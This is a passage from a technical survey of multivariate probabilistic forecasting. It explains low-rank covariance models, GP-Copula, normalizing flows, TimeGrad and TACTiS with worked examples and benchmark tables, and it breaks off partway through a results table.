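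A low rank works well when a few causes, such as weather or holidays, move many series at once, but badly when the series have many small, unrelated links. If a hundred pairs of shops each share a car park and have nothing else in common, an exact description needs at least a hundred factors. The form also needs fewer numbers than a full matrix only if r is below (N − 1)/2. With only three series and one factor, both need six.

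The form also ties correlations to variances. In the example, rain links umbrellas to raincoats but also raises the variance of each from 1 to 5. *FaCoDiff* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having its network predict the variances separately, then shrinking D so that the factors and the noise together produce the predicted variances. If the predicted variance is 1 for all three products, the noise variances become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 and the loadings 0.71, 0.89 and 0.89, while the correlations stay at 0.63 and 0.8.

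### Computing the likelihood

The Gaussian loss needs two quantities from Σ: its determinant, and the squared distance $e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e$, where e = y − μ is the forecast error. Salinas and colleagues obtain both from a small r by r matrix,

$$C = I_r + V^{\top}D^{-1}V.$$

For the determinant, arrange the pieces in one larger matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} I_r & -V^{\top} \\ V & D \end{pmatrix}.$$

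Elimination gives the determinant of M in two ways. Using the top left block to clear V leaves D + VVᵀ in the bottom right corner, so |M| = |D + VVᵀ|. Using the bottom right block to clear −Vᵀ leaves C in the top left corner, so |M| = |D||C|. The two must be equal, which is the matrix determinant lemma:

$$\log|\Sigma| = \log|C| + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log d_i .$$

For the distance, it is enough to solve Σz = e. Written out, this is Dz + Vw = e, where w = Vᵀz has only r entries. It follows that z = D⁻¹(e − Vw). Multiplying by Vᵀ and collecting the terms in w gives Cw = u, with u = VᵀD⁻¹e. So the program only has to solve a system of r equations, and substituting the solution back gives

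$$e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e = e^{\top}D^{-1}e - u^{\top}C^{-1}u .$$

This is the Woodbury identity applied to e. The first term on the right is what the squared distance would be if all the variation were separate noise. The second term reduces that distance to account for the part of the error that the shared factors can explain.

In the rain example, C is the single number 1 + (1 + 4 + 4) = 10, so the determinant of Σ is also 10. Suppose all three products sell one unit more than forecast, so e = (1, 1, 1). Then eᵀe = 3 and u = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the squared distance is 3 − 25/10 = 0.5. If umbrellas instead sell one unit less than forecast while the others sell one more, u falls to 1 and the squared distance is 3 − 1/10 = 2.9. The total loss is 4.2 in the first case and 5.4 in the second. The model gives the first outcome a higher probability because a wet week would raise sales of all three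 products.

Sampling also takes little computation. For the road sensors, the program draws 10 factor values f and 963 noise values ε, then computes μ + Vf + ε.

### GP-Copula

In Vec-LSTM, the output layer has separate weights for each row of V. GP-Copula, which keeps a separate LSTM state $h_{i,t}$ for each series, computes the rows with shared weights. It first joins the state to a vector of features $e_i$ that describes the series. The features can be known facts about the series or numbers that the model learns in training. From the combined vector $a_{i,t} = [h_{i,t}; e_i]$, the model computes

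$$\mu_{i,t} = w_\mu^{\top} a_{i,t}, \qquad d_{i,t} = \text{softplus}(w_d^{\top} a_{i,t}), \qquad v_{i,t} = W_v\, a_{i,t}.$$

The weights $w_\mu$, $w_d$ and $W_v$ are shared by all series, so their number doesn't depend on N. This is why GP-Copula has only 44,000 parameters on the traffic data. The full-covariance Vec-LSTM has 38 million, which is consistent with a network that outputs all 963² entries of a square matrix, with 40 weights and a bias for each. About half of those entries are redundant.

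Two series have correlated forecast errors if the network computes similar loadings from their states and features. The loadings can change every hour. "GP" stands for Gaussian process, which gives a joint Gaussian distribution for any set of points. Here the points are the vectors $a_{i,t}$, and the covariance of two of them is the product of their loadings. A forecaster could replace or supplement this formula with prior knowledge, such as the distance between two sensors.

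The rule works for any set of series, so training can use a few at a time. Each training example in the main experiments contained a random group of 20 series. This is valid because, as Zheng and Sun explain, any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also jointly Gaussian, and its covariance follows from deleting the other rows of D and V. A given pair of road sensors appears together in only about one example in 2,400, but the network doesn't have to learn each pair separately because every group trains the same weights.

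The other half of the name refers to the copula. Web page views and taxi rides are far from Gaussian, and their scales differ enormously. Sklar's theorem allows a model to handle the two problems separately, because any joint distribution function can be written as

$$F(z_1, \dots, z_N) = C\big(F_1(z_1), \dots, F_N(z_N)\big),$$

where the $F_i$ are the marginal distribution functions and C, the copula, contains only the dependence. (This C has nothing to do with the r by r matrix above.) GP-Copula uses a Gaussian copula and estimates the marginals from past data:

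1. For each series, take 100 past observations. The empirical distribution function $\hat F_i(z)$ is the share of them that are no larger than z.
2. Replace each value z with $x = \Phi^{-1}(\hat F_i(z))$, the point on a standard bell curve that has the same share below it. The median becomes 0 and the 90th percentile becomes 1.28.
3. Train the network to predict the mean and covariance of the transformed values.
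4. To forecast, draw x from the predicted Gaussian, compute Φ(x), and look up the value at that quantile of the 100 observations.

If the network predicts a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for tomorrow's page views, the median forecast is the 84th percentile of the 100 past values, and the central 90% interval runs from the 57th percentile to the 97th. The empirical distribution describes the data, not the model's errors. The network's mean and covariance determine which part of that distribution is likely at each step.

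The transformation assumes that the marginal distributions are stationary, so that the next values come from the same range as the last 100. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a trend violates this. If a series grows by one unit a day, tomorrow's value is above everything in the window, and a plain lookup in step 4 can't return it. They suggest removing the trend first or forecasting the changes from one step to the next. The window is also short for hourly data, covering about four days rather than a full week.

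The method also clips shares to between 2.1% and 97.9%, so no transformed value lies beyond about ±2.04. If a Wikipedia page gets a hundred times its usual traffic, that day counts the same in the training loss as the third-busiest of the previous hundred days. Clipping loses information about the tails, but it probably makes training more stable.

GP-Copula, like the other models in the comparison, treats errors at different time steps as independent. Zheng and Sun examined the errors of a version without the copula on hourly data and found clear correlations from one hour to the next. They let the shared factors persist over time, so that a recent error also shifts the next forecast. This lowered CRPS-Sum on eight of nine datasets but raised it from 0.0068 to 0.0117 on exchange rates. The average reduction over all nine was 14%.

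### The 2019 results

The six datasets range from 8 series to 2,000. They cover exchange rates, electricity customers, road sensors, Wikipedia pages, the hourly output of 137 solar plants in Alabama and half-hourly taxi traffic at 1,214 locations in New York. Salinas and colleagues trained each network once on the data before a cutoff date, then forecast 24 steps ahead (30 for the daily datasets) from later starting points. They used 7 starting points for hourly data, 57 for taxis and 5 for the rest, and repeated the whole procedure three times. They tuned the learning rate and network size only for the diagonal Vec-LSTM with scaling, on two of the datasets, and used the same settings for every other network.

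The table gives the average CRPS-Sum from Salinas and colleagues (lower is better). "Scaling" is the method from DeepAR.

| Model | Σ | Transformation | Exchange | Solar | Electricity | Traffic | Taxi | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | fixed | none | 0.010 | 0.524 | 0.031 | 0.144 | 0.292 | 3.400 |
| GARCH | factors | none | 0.020 | 0.869 | 0.278 | 0.368 | – | – |
| Vec-LSTM | diagonal | none | 0.009 | 0.470 | 0.731 | 0.110 | 0.429 | 0.801 |
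| Vec-LSTM | diagonal | scaling | 0.008 | 0.391 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.506 | 0.133 |
| Vec-LSTM | full | none | 0.646 | 0.956 | 0.999 | – | – | – |
| Vec-LSTM | full | scaling | 0.394 | 0.920 | 0.747 | – | – | – |
| Vec-LSTM | low rank | copula | 0.007 | 0.319 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| GP | low rank | none | 0.011 | 0.828 | 0.947 | 2.198 | 0.425 | 0.933 |
| GP | low rank | scaling | 0.009 | 0.368 | 0.022 | 0.079 | 0.183 | 1.483 |
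| GP-Copula | low rank | copula | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.086 |

GP-Copula is best or tied for best on three datasets and close to the best on Solar, Electricity and Taxi. The second-best model on average is the diagonal Vec-LSTM with scaling, whose CRPS-Sum is 1.4 times GP-Copula's. Most of that gap comes from Taxi and Wikipedia, since the diagonal model's score is 4% to 16% higher on the other four datasets. The Taxi result is uncertain because GP-Copula's score of 0.208 has a standard deviation of 0.183 over the three runs.

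The data transformation clearly matters. The three GP models differ only in that respect, and on Electricity, scaling alone cuts the CRPS-Sum from 0.947 to 0.022. The copula's advantage over simple scaling comes almost entirely from Wikipedia, where the scaled model failed. On the remaining datasets, the copula does modestly better on three and modestly worse on two.

The full-covariance Vec-LSTM failed on every dataset. On the three largest, it ran out of memory or produced invalid numbers. Without scaling, it scored 0.999 on Electricity, on a relative metric where forecasting zero for every customer would score 1.

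The same model also failed on the exchange rates, where the number of parameters can't be the main reason. With only eight currencies, a full matrix has 36 distinct entries, fewer than the 88 numbers in the rank-10 form. Differences in scale can't be the main reason either, since the diagonal model did well on these data without any transformation. Salinas and colleagues don't explain this particular failure.

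One likely cause is numerical. In GP-Copula's forecasts, most correlations between the exchange rates are close to 1, because all the rates are against the US dollar. A covariance matrix with such correlations is nearly singular, so it allows almost no variation in some directions. Suppose two series have a standard deviation of 1 and a predicted correlation of 0.999. If one comes out 0.5 above its predicted mean and the other 0.5 below, the squared distance in the loss is 500. With a predicted correlation of zero, it would be 0.5. A few errors like this can destabilize training. For this reason, *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) keeps the diagonal of the Cholesky factor above 0.05 in a model of temperature, humidity, wind and pressure. The effect of such a floor depends on the units. If a series has been divided by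 10, a floor of 0.05 equals 0.5 in the original units.

The Gaussian loss makes the problem worse because it grows with the square of the error. In *MVG-CRPS*, Zheng and Sun (2024) propose a loss that first converts the errors into uncorrelated values with variance 1 and then applies the CRPS to each. An error of 10 standard deviations then adds about 16 times as much to the loss as an error of one standard deviation, compared with 100 times as much in the squared term of the Gaussian loss. They report that the new loss improves accuracy and robustness on real data.

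A full covariance matrix can be trained at this size. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) compares all three forms in one model with an eight-dimensional Gaussian. The full and low-rank versions both have an energy score of 1.207, and the diagonal version is slightly worse at 1.217. So the 2019 failure is better evidence about one implementation and its settings than about full covariance in general.

Salinas and colleagues also varied the rank of their own model on the electricity data, running each setting five times. The table shows some of the average losses (negative log-likelihood, so lower is better).

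| Rank | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −288.9 | −291.4 |
| 8 | −330.2 | −333.6 |
| 32 | −345.2 | −341.8 |
| 64 | −360.5 | −338.5 |
| 128 | −393.7 | −326.6 |
| 256 | −423.1 | −238.0 |

The training loss keeps falling as the rank rises, but the test loss is lowest at 32 and much worse at 256, so the model is clearly overfitting. At rank 256 the low-rank form also takes more numbers than a full matrix, 95,090 against 68,635 for 370 customers. Going from rank 1 to rank 8 gives over 80% of the improvement between 1 and 32, and the confidence intervals for ranks 8 and 32 overlap, so the choice of 10 for the main experiments seems reasonable, at least for electricity. The experiment didn't include rank 0, so it doesn't show how a diagonal matrix would have done.

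The results also depend on the implementation. The supplement includes a second version of GP-Copula, written for GluonTS, that trained on groups of two series instead of 20. Its CRPS-Sum was 36% lower than the first version's on both Traffic (0.050) and Wikipedia (0.055) but 20% higher on Solar (0.404), where it did worse than the diagonal Vec-LSTM. These differences are larger than many of the differences between models in the main table. Later papers that report GP-Copula results may be using either version.

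VAR's ranking is just as uncertain. In the 2019 experiments, its CRPS-Sum on exchange rates was about 40% higher than GP-Copula's. Zheng and Sun ran each model ten times and used a GP model without the copula. In their comparison, VAR scored 0.0033, about half the GP model's 0.0068. The two papers used differently prepared data, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

### How much the covariance helps

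The 2019 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the covariance. The only models that differ in Σ alone are the diagonal and full Vec-LSTMs, and the full ones failed. Salinas and colleagues tested the low-rank Vec-LSTM only with the copula and the diagonal one only without it, so either change could explain a difference between them. The GP models can't be compared with each other to measure the effect, because they all have a low-rank Σ. GP-Copula beats the diagonal Vec-LSTM, but the two also differ in network design, the use of random groups and the transformation, so the improvement can't be attributed to the covariance alone.

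Among the Vec-LSTM models, the low-rank copula model has a better marginal CRPS than the diagonal model with scaling (1.1 times GP-Copula's score on average, against 1.4) but a worse CRPS-Sum (1.7 times, against 1.4). This is the opposite of what one would expect if the covariance were the main benefit, since a better covariance should mostly improve forecasts of the total. The copula may have improved the individual forecasts while something else about the model harmed the total.

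The squared errors in the supplement, which measure only the mean forecast, give some indirect evidence for the covariance. For the total of all series, the diagonal Vec-LSTM with scaling has a lower average squared error than GP-Copula on every dataset except Taxi, but a higher CRPS-Sum on all six. So GP-Copula's advantage on totals seems to come from a better spread around the mean, which is where a covariance should help. This is far from conclusive, because many of the gaps in squared error are within the variation between runs, and the copula also changes the shape of the distribution.

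DeepAR would have been the natural comparison, since it has no dependence between series at all. The reviewers for NeurIPS complained that VAR and GARCH were weak baselines, and the area chair's summary for NeurIPS (2019) notes that the authors responded with new experiments. The supplement does compare GP-Copula with DeepAR, but only on the marginal CRPS:

| Model | Exchange | Solar | Electricity | Traffic | Taxi | Wikipedia |
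|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.007 | 0.379 | 0.063 | 0.147 | 0.332 | 0.337 |
| GP-Copula | 0.008 | 0.371 | 0.056 | 0.133 | 0.360 | 0.236 |
| GP-Copula, GluonTS version | 0.009 | 0.416 | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.339 | 0.244 |

DeepAR is slightly better than the original GP-Copula on Exchange and Taxi, and better than the GluonTS version on Solar as well. Someone who only needs to forecast each series separately would gain little from GP-Copula on these three datasets. GP-Copula's clear win on Wikipedia may come more from the copula transformation than from the covariance, since the marginal CRPS doesn't measure dependence. The paper doesn't report DeepAR's CRPS-Sum, which would have shown what joint modeling adds to the forecast of a total.

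Li and colleagues ran a much cleaner test in 2026 with FaCoDiff, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast in a series of small steps. The covariance of the noise has eight shared factors. They switched these factors on and off while keeping the pretrained base model, random seeds and training budget the same. They tested four variants of the model with three seeds each, on Solar and on a weather dataset with 21 variables.

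The factors lowered the CRPS of the total (with each series standardized first) by 20% to 22% on Solar and by 2% to 7% on Weather. They improved it in all 12 matched pairs on Solar and 11 of 12 on Weather. The energy score improved less, falling by 4.8% on Solar and 2.9% on Weather with the rest of the model complete. Li and colleagues also shuffled the finished samples to break their pairing across variables, as in the umbrella and raincoat example, and the scores for the total got worse on both datasets.

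These percentages may not carry over to DeepVAR. FaCoDiff doesn't feed its samples back in, so its forecasts for one hour and the next are independent given the past data. A diagonal Vec-LSTM does feed its samples back in, which recovers some correlation and leaves less for an explicit covariance to add. However, the factors helped FaCoDiff even though a diffusion model's denoising network can also create dependence between series by itself. The large difference between Solar and Weather suggests the benefit depends heavily on the data. It is probably greatest when one cause, such as cloud cover, moves most of the series in the same direction.

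## Richer output distributions, 2020 to 2024

DeepVAR and GP-Copula both use a Gaussian to describe how series move together. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups kept the network that summarizes the past but replaced the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution. In 2024, Zheng and Sun kept the Gaussian but dropped the assumption that errors at one time step are unrelated to those at the next.

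### What a Gaussian cannot represent

A Gaussian has a single peak. Suppose an accident may close a lane in the next hour, and a road sensor is equally likely to count 20 or 100 cars. The Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation (60 and 40) peaks at 60, which won't happen, and puts a 7% probability on a negative count. A Gaussian is also symmetric, so for a slow-selling product with mean sales of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, it puts a quarter of the probability below zero.

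Gaussian dependence also weakens in the extremes. If two series have a correlation of 0.5 and one exceeds its 95th percentile, the other has a 24% probability of exceeding its own. This probability falls to 13% at the 99th percentile and 5% at the 99.9th. In a market crash or a heatwave, dependence tends to strengthen instead, and series that are loosely related on ordinary days become extreme together.

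GP-Copula partly deals with the first two problems because it takes the shape of each series' distribution from past data, which can be skewed or have two peaks. But it still models the dependence between series as Gaussian.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts from simple noise and bends it into the shape of the data with an invertible function. Rasul, Sheikh and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting via Conditioned Normalizing Flows*, put such a function on top of an LSTM. The function f turns the data vector $y_t$ into a noise vector z of the same length, and its shape depends on the state $h_t$. The density of the data then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

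$$p(y_t \mid h_t) = \mathcal{N}(z;\, 0, I)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial y_t}\right|, \qquad z = f(y_t;\, h_t).$$

The determinant corrects for how f stretches or compresses distances. With one series and z = log y, a value of y = 2 corresponds to z = 0.69, where the standard normal density is 0.314. The slope of the logarithm at 2 is 1/2, so a short interval around y = 2 maps to one about half as long on the z axis, and the density of y is 0.157. The resulting distribution of y is skewed and covers only positive values. If f is the linear map $z = L^{-1}(y_t - \mu_t)$, the formula gives DeepVAR's Gaussian with Σ = LLᵀ, so a flow generalizes DeepVAR's output layer.

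For a general function of 963 variables, the determinant would take far too long to compute. The simpler of the two flows that Rasul and colleagues used, Real NVP, avoids this by changing only half of the vector at a time. Each layer splits its input into parts a and b, and computes

$$a' = a, \qquad b' = b \odot \exp\big(s(a, h_t)\big) + m(a, h_t),$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and s and m are ordinary neural networks. Since a passes through unchanged, the program can always recompute s and m and undo the step, so the networks themselves needn't be invertible. The log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of s. The next layer swaps the roles of the two halves. Rasul and colleagues stacked five such layers and trained the whole model by maximizing the exact likelihood, as in DeepVAR.

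One layer can create dependence that a covariance matrix cannot capture. For example, two series a and b might have s = −0.5a and m = 0. To draw a sample, the program draws two independent noise values, uses the first as a, and multiplies the second by exp(0.5a) to get b. The standard deviation of b is 2.7 when a is 2 and 0.37 when a is −2, even though the correlation between a and b is exactly zero.

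The second flow, the masked autoregressive flow (MAF), shifts and scales each series by amounts that depend on all the series before it in a fixed order. In training, all the real values are available, so the program can transform every series at once. In sampling, it has to generate the series one at a time, so it can compute series 963 only after the 962 before it.

Flows also need continuous data, because a model that can concentrate its density on whole numbers can raise the likelihood of count data without limit. Rasul and colleagues therefore added random noise between 0 and 1 to the taxi and Wikipedia counts.

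The first test of the design used a simulated pipe that splits into two branches and rejoins. The trained model reproduced both the covariance between the branches and the delay as liquid moves from one sensor to the next. But a Gaussian DeepVAR can represent both patterns too, so the test only checks that the model works and doesn't show that it needs a normalizing flow.

### TimeGrad

*Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Rasul, Seward and colleagues, 2021) introduced TimeGrad, which replaces the flow with a diffusion model. *MG-TSD* (2024), which presents a later diffusion forecaster, describes TimeGrad as the first use of diffusion for multivariate forecasting. Only TimeGrad's output is new, since its recurrent part is an LSTM of the same size as in the 2019 Vec-LSTM and also keeps one state for all series.

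A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The data vector $y_t$ gets noisier in 100 small steps, and there is a formula for jumping straight to step n:

$$y_t^{(n)} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\; y_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1-\beta_k), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The constants $\beta_k$ rise from 0.0001 to 0.1. At step 50 the noisy vector is 0.53 times the data plus 0.85 times the noise, and by step 100 only 7.5% of the original value is left. Training works as follows:

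1. Run the LSTM up to time t to get the state $h_t$.
2. Pick a random step n from 1 to 100, draw noise ε, and compute the noisy vector.
3. Let a second network predict ε from the noisy vector, n and $h_t$.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

For example, if a scaled value is 2 and the noise is 0.5, the denoising network receives 1.49 at step 50 and should output 0.5. The network receives all the series at once, so it can learn how they depend on each other. If the noisy values for umbrellas and raincoats are both high, a rainy week is a more likely explanation than two separate bursts of noise. The calculation doesn't use a covariance matrix, inverse or determinant.

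To forecast, TimeGrad starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. With $\hat\varepsilon$ for the network's prediction and z for fresh noise, each step is

$$y_t^{(n-1)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(y_t^{(n)} - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\hat\varepsilon\right) + \sigma_n z .$$

The noise schedule determines $\sigma_n$, and the last step adds no noise. The 100 steps produce one draw of $y_t$. The program feeds this draw back into the LSTM, as DeepVAR does, and starts again from pure noise for the next hour. A 24-hour scenario therefore takes 2,400 sequential passes through the denoising network. Rasul and colleagues varied the number of noise steps on the electricity data and found that about 10 worked nearly as well as 100, which would reduce the total to 240 passes.

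They also argue that diffusion handles separate peaks better than flows. A flow is continuous, so it can stretch a single cloud of noise into two clumps but can't fully separate them. In the accident example, it would leave a small amount of probability between 20 and 100 cars.

### The results on the 2019 datasets

The table combines the average CRPS-Sum (lower is better) from the two papers by Rasul and colleagues. The figures for Vec-LSTM and GP-Copula come from Salinas and colleagues (2019). "Transformer with MAF" replaces the LSTM with a transformer, which uses attention instead of a running state. Attention takes a weighted average over all earlier time steps, with weights that the network computes from the data.

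| Model | Exchange | Solar | Electricity | Traffic | Taxi | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec-LSTM, diagonal | 0.008 | 0.391 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.506 | 0.133 |
| GP-Copula | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.086 |
| LSTM with Real NVP | 0.006 | 0.331 | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.175 | 0.078 |
| LSTM with MAF | 0.005 | 0.315 | 0.021 | 0.069 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with MAF | 0.005 | 0.301 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.179 | 0.063 |
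| TimeGrad | 0.006 | 0.287 | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

The flows outperform the diagonal Vec-LSTM on every dataset. The comparison is fairly direct for the two LSTM versions because they use the LSTM settings from 2019 and one state for all series. Real NVP roughly matches GP-Copula on Electricity and Traffic. Relative to GP-Copula, the transformer with MAF lowers CRPS-Sum by 11% to 29%, and TimeGrad lowers it by about 15% on the first three datasets and about 45% on the other three.

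Rasul and colleagues compared their models only with the first version of GP-Copula, so their comparison calls for caution. The GluonTS version scored 0.050 on Traffic and 0.055 on Wikipedia, better than the best flow on both datasets but not as good as TimeGrad.

The flows' advantage also doesn't extend to the individual series. The transformer with MAF has a worse marginal CRPS than GP-Copula on four of the six datasets, including Wikipedia (0.274 against 0.236) and exchange rates (0.012 against 0.008).

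TimeGrad's 0.044 on Traffic and GP-Copula's 0.078 may also come from different data. The 2020 and 2021 papers both describe their data preparation as identical to that of 2019, but the 2020 paper lists 10,413 time steps for Traffic and the 2021 paper only 4,001. Plain VAR scores 0.144 on Traffic in the 2020 paper and 0.29 in the 2021 paper.

### Attention-based copulas

Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados (2022), in *TACTiS*, went back to the copula but dropped the Gaussian. TACTiS learns both the marginals and the dependence with neural networks. It treats every value of every series as a separate item, so a 24-hour forecast for 321 electricity customers has 7,704 unknown items. The forecast takes four steps:

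1. A transformer encodes each item, known or unknown, as a vector that combines its time stamp and other inputs with information from related items.
2. For each unknown item k, a small network produces an increasing function $F_k$ that maps values to the range from 0 to 1. This is the item's marginal distribution.
3. The program puts the unknown items in a random order and draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each. The first is uniform. For each later item, an attention network looks up the known items and the numbers already drawn, and outputs a histogram to draw from.
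4. The program converts each u into a forecast value by inverting $F_k$.

The third step builds the copula density as a product,

$$c(u_1, \dots, u_d) = 1 \times c_2(u_2 \mid u_1) \times \dots \times c_d(u_d \mid u_1, \dots, u_{d-1}),$$

and since each histogram can have any shape, so can the dependence. Drouin and colleagues tested this on pairs of values that form an X when plotted, a pattern that a Gaussian copula can't represent, and the learned copula matched it closely.

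A true copula must have uniform marginals, but the product guarantees this only for the first item. The network could learn wrong marginals and a distorted copula that cancel each other out. Random ordering solves this problem in theory. If the network gives the same joint distribution for every order, and the first item in each order is uniform, then every item must be uniform. But d items have d! possible orders, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

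In *TACTiS-2*, Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) found a simpler way, which is to train the marginals first, as if all the items were independent, then freeze them and train the copula. They prove that this gives a valid copula if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. In their tests, it needed two to six times less computation than the original TACTiS and reached a better log score on all five datasets. Without the two stages, the new architecture did only slightly better than the old one.

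Sampling is slow because each draw depends on the previous ones. The table shows the number of network evaluations that must run one after another for a 24-hour forecast of 963 road sensors. These counts don't measure running time, because the evaluations differ in size and a program can compute many scenarios in parallel.

| Output | Sequential evaluations |
|---|---|
| Gaussian (DeepVAR) | 24 |
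| Real NVP, five layers | 120 |
| TimeGrad, 100 noise steps | 2,400 |
| TACTiS | 23,112 |
| MAF, five layers | 115,560 |

Drouin and colleagues cut their solar forecasts from 24 hours to 12 because the longer horizon was too demanding for the transformer-based models. They also found that the learned marginals had badly shaped tails, so they rescaled every u to between 0.05 and 0.95 before converting it. TACTiS samples therefore never fall outside the middle 90% of their marginal distributions. This seriously limits a model whose flexible dependence should be most useful in the extremes.

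### A test with equal tuning

The early results for flows and diffusion came from the models' own developers, who compared them with published figures. Drouin and colleagues instead retrained all the models on five datasets from a public archive. For each model on each dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings, with five training runs per combination, and chose the combination whose worst run was best. They then retrained each model at six successive dates. Ashok and colleagues later added TACTiS-2 under the same protocol, but their CRPS-Sum figures for the older models match those from 2022, so the two papers should be counted as a single test.

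In the table, GP-Copula is the GluonTS version, and "Flow" is the transformer-based flow model from 2020. FRED-MD contains monthly economic indicators, and KDD Cup contains 270 hourly series. Exponential smoothing is a classical method that forecasts each series separately. The last column gives the average rank among eight models.

| Model | Electricity | FRED-MD | KDD Cup | Solar | Traffic | Average rank |
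|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.408 | 0.678 | 0.353 | 6.0 |
| Flow | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.507 | 0.242 | 5.4 |
| TimeGrad | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.326 | 0.540 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| GP-Copula | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.290 | 0.254 | 0.145 | 3.8 |
| TACTiS | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.071 | 2.4 |
| TACTiS-2 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.234 | 0.240 | 0.078 | 1.9 |

The earlier ranking, in which flows and diffusion beat GP-Copula, is mostly reversed here. GP-Copula beats the flow on every dataset except KDD Cup, and it beats TimeGrad on every dataset except Traffic. On Solar, its error is about half of theirs. Ashok and colleagues also report the energy score, on which GP-Copula again has a better average rank than either. On the economic indicators, the flow and TimeGrad both do much worse than exponential smoothing.

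TACTiS-2 beats GP-Copula on all five datasets, by 5% on Solar and by 19% to 48% on the others. The developers of TACTiS reported these gains themselves, but the gains are more convincing than the earlier ones because every model had the same tuning budget.

It's less clear that the gains came from the richer distribution. GP-Copula and TACTiS share their weights across series and train on random groups of 20, while the flow and TimeGrad take in the whole vector at once, like Vec-LSTM. The models that use random groups also trained on more batches, about 43 times as many on Traffic, because each batch contained fewer series. So the ranking may reflect how the models process the series as much as the shape of their output. FaCoDiff's gains from explicit covariance factors also suggest that a flexible output doesn't automatically capture dependence.

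*Multi-scale Attention Flow for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) combines Real NVP, a normalizing flow, with an attention network that doesn't take its own samples as input. *PaP-NF* (2026) is a long-range forecaster whose last stage is a flow conditioned on recent values and a summary of the wider context.

### Errors that persist over time

DeepVAR, GP-Copula, the autoregressive flows and TimeGrad all draw independent noise at every time step. This is harmless if the state $h_t$ captures everything that carries over between steps. But if roadworks begin on Monday and the network has no input for them, its traffic forecasts for nearby roads may be too high hour after hour. TACTiS can represent this dependence between time steps directly, because its copula covers the unknown values at all time steps.

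Zheng and Sun add them to a Gaussian model. Within a time step they keep the low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance, with errors $e_t = V_t f_t + \varepsilon_t$. They then let each shared factor in f follow its own process over time, independent of the other factors. If $c_{st}$ is the correlation of a factor between times s and t, the errors at the two times have the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_s, e_t) = c_{st}\, V_s V_t^{\top} \qquad (s \neq t).$$

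All the factors share the same correlation $c_{st}$, which the network computes as a weighted average of a few fixed curves and a term for independence. One of the curves gives a correlation of 0.64 between neighboring hours and 0.17 at two hours. If this curve has a weight of 40% and independence has 60%, the correlations fall to 0.26 and 0.07. The weights depend on the state, so they can change during the day. In one example from hourly data, the correlation was mild most of the time and peaked around 17:00.

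Training uses the joint likelihood of a window of consecutive steps, the same length as the forecast. The same matrix identities as before limit the size of the matrices to invert. With 24 steps and 10 factors, the largest is 240 by 240, regardless of the number of series.

At forecast time, the model uses its latest errors to correct the next forecast. In the earlier shop example, sales of hats, umbrellas and raincoats respond to rain with strengths of 1, 2 and 2, and each product has separate noise with variance 1. Suppose the rain factor has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next. Yesterday hats sold 2 more than forecast, and umbrellas and raincoats 4 more each. The best estimate of yesterday's rain factor is then (2 + 8 + 8)/10 = 1.8, so the expected value for today is 0.9. The model raises today's forecasts by 0.9 for hats and 1.8 each for umbrellas and raincoats. The forecasts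 also become more certain, with the variance for umbrellas falling from 5 to 4.1. For later days, the model treats its own sampled errors as if it had observed them.

If umbrellas had sold 4 more than forecast and raincoats 4 fewer, the estimate would be zero and the forecasts would not change. If only umbrellas had sold 4 more, the program would raise the forecasts for all three products, because it carries errors forward only through the shared factors. The method therefore suits causes that affect many series, but not a lasting change in just one. The fixed curves are also never negative, so the model can't represent errors that alternate between too high and too low.

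Zheng and Sun tested the method on two base models, the GP model without the copula and a transformer with the same kind of output. They tuned each base model first and used the same learning rate and network size with and without correlated errors. The table gives the average CRPS-Sum over ten runs.

| Dataset | GP, independent errors | GP, correlated errors | Transformer, independent errors | Transformer, correlated errors |
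|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.0068 | 0.0117 | 0.0055 | 0.0042 |
| Solar | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.496 | 0.413 |
| Electricity | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| Traffic | 0.110 | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.098 |
| Wikipedia | 0.175 | 0.074 | 0.084 | 0.050 |
| M4 (hourly, mixed sources) | 0.061 | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| M1 (quarterly, mixed sources) | 0.394 | 0.354 | 0.445 | 0.437 |
| PeMS03 (road traffic) | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
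| Uber pickups | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.051 |

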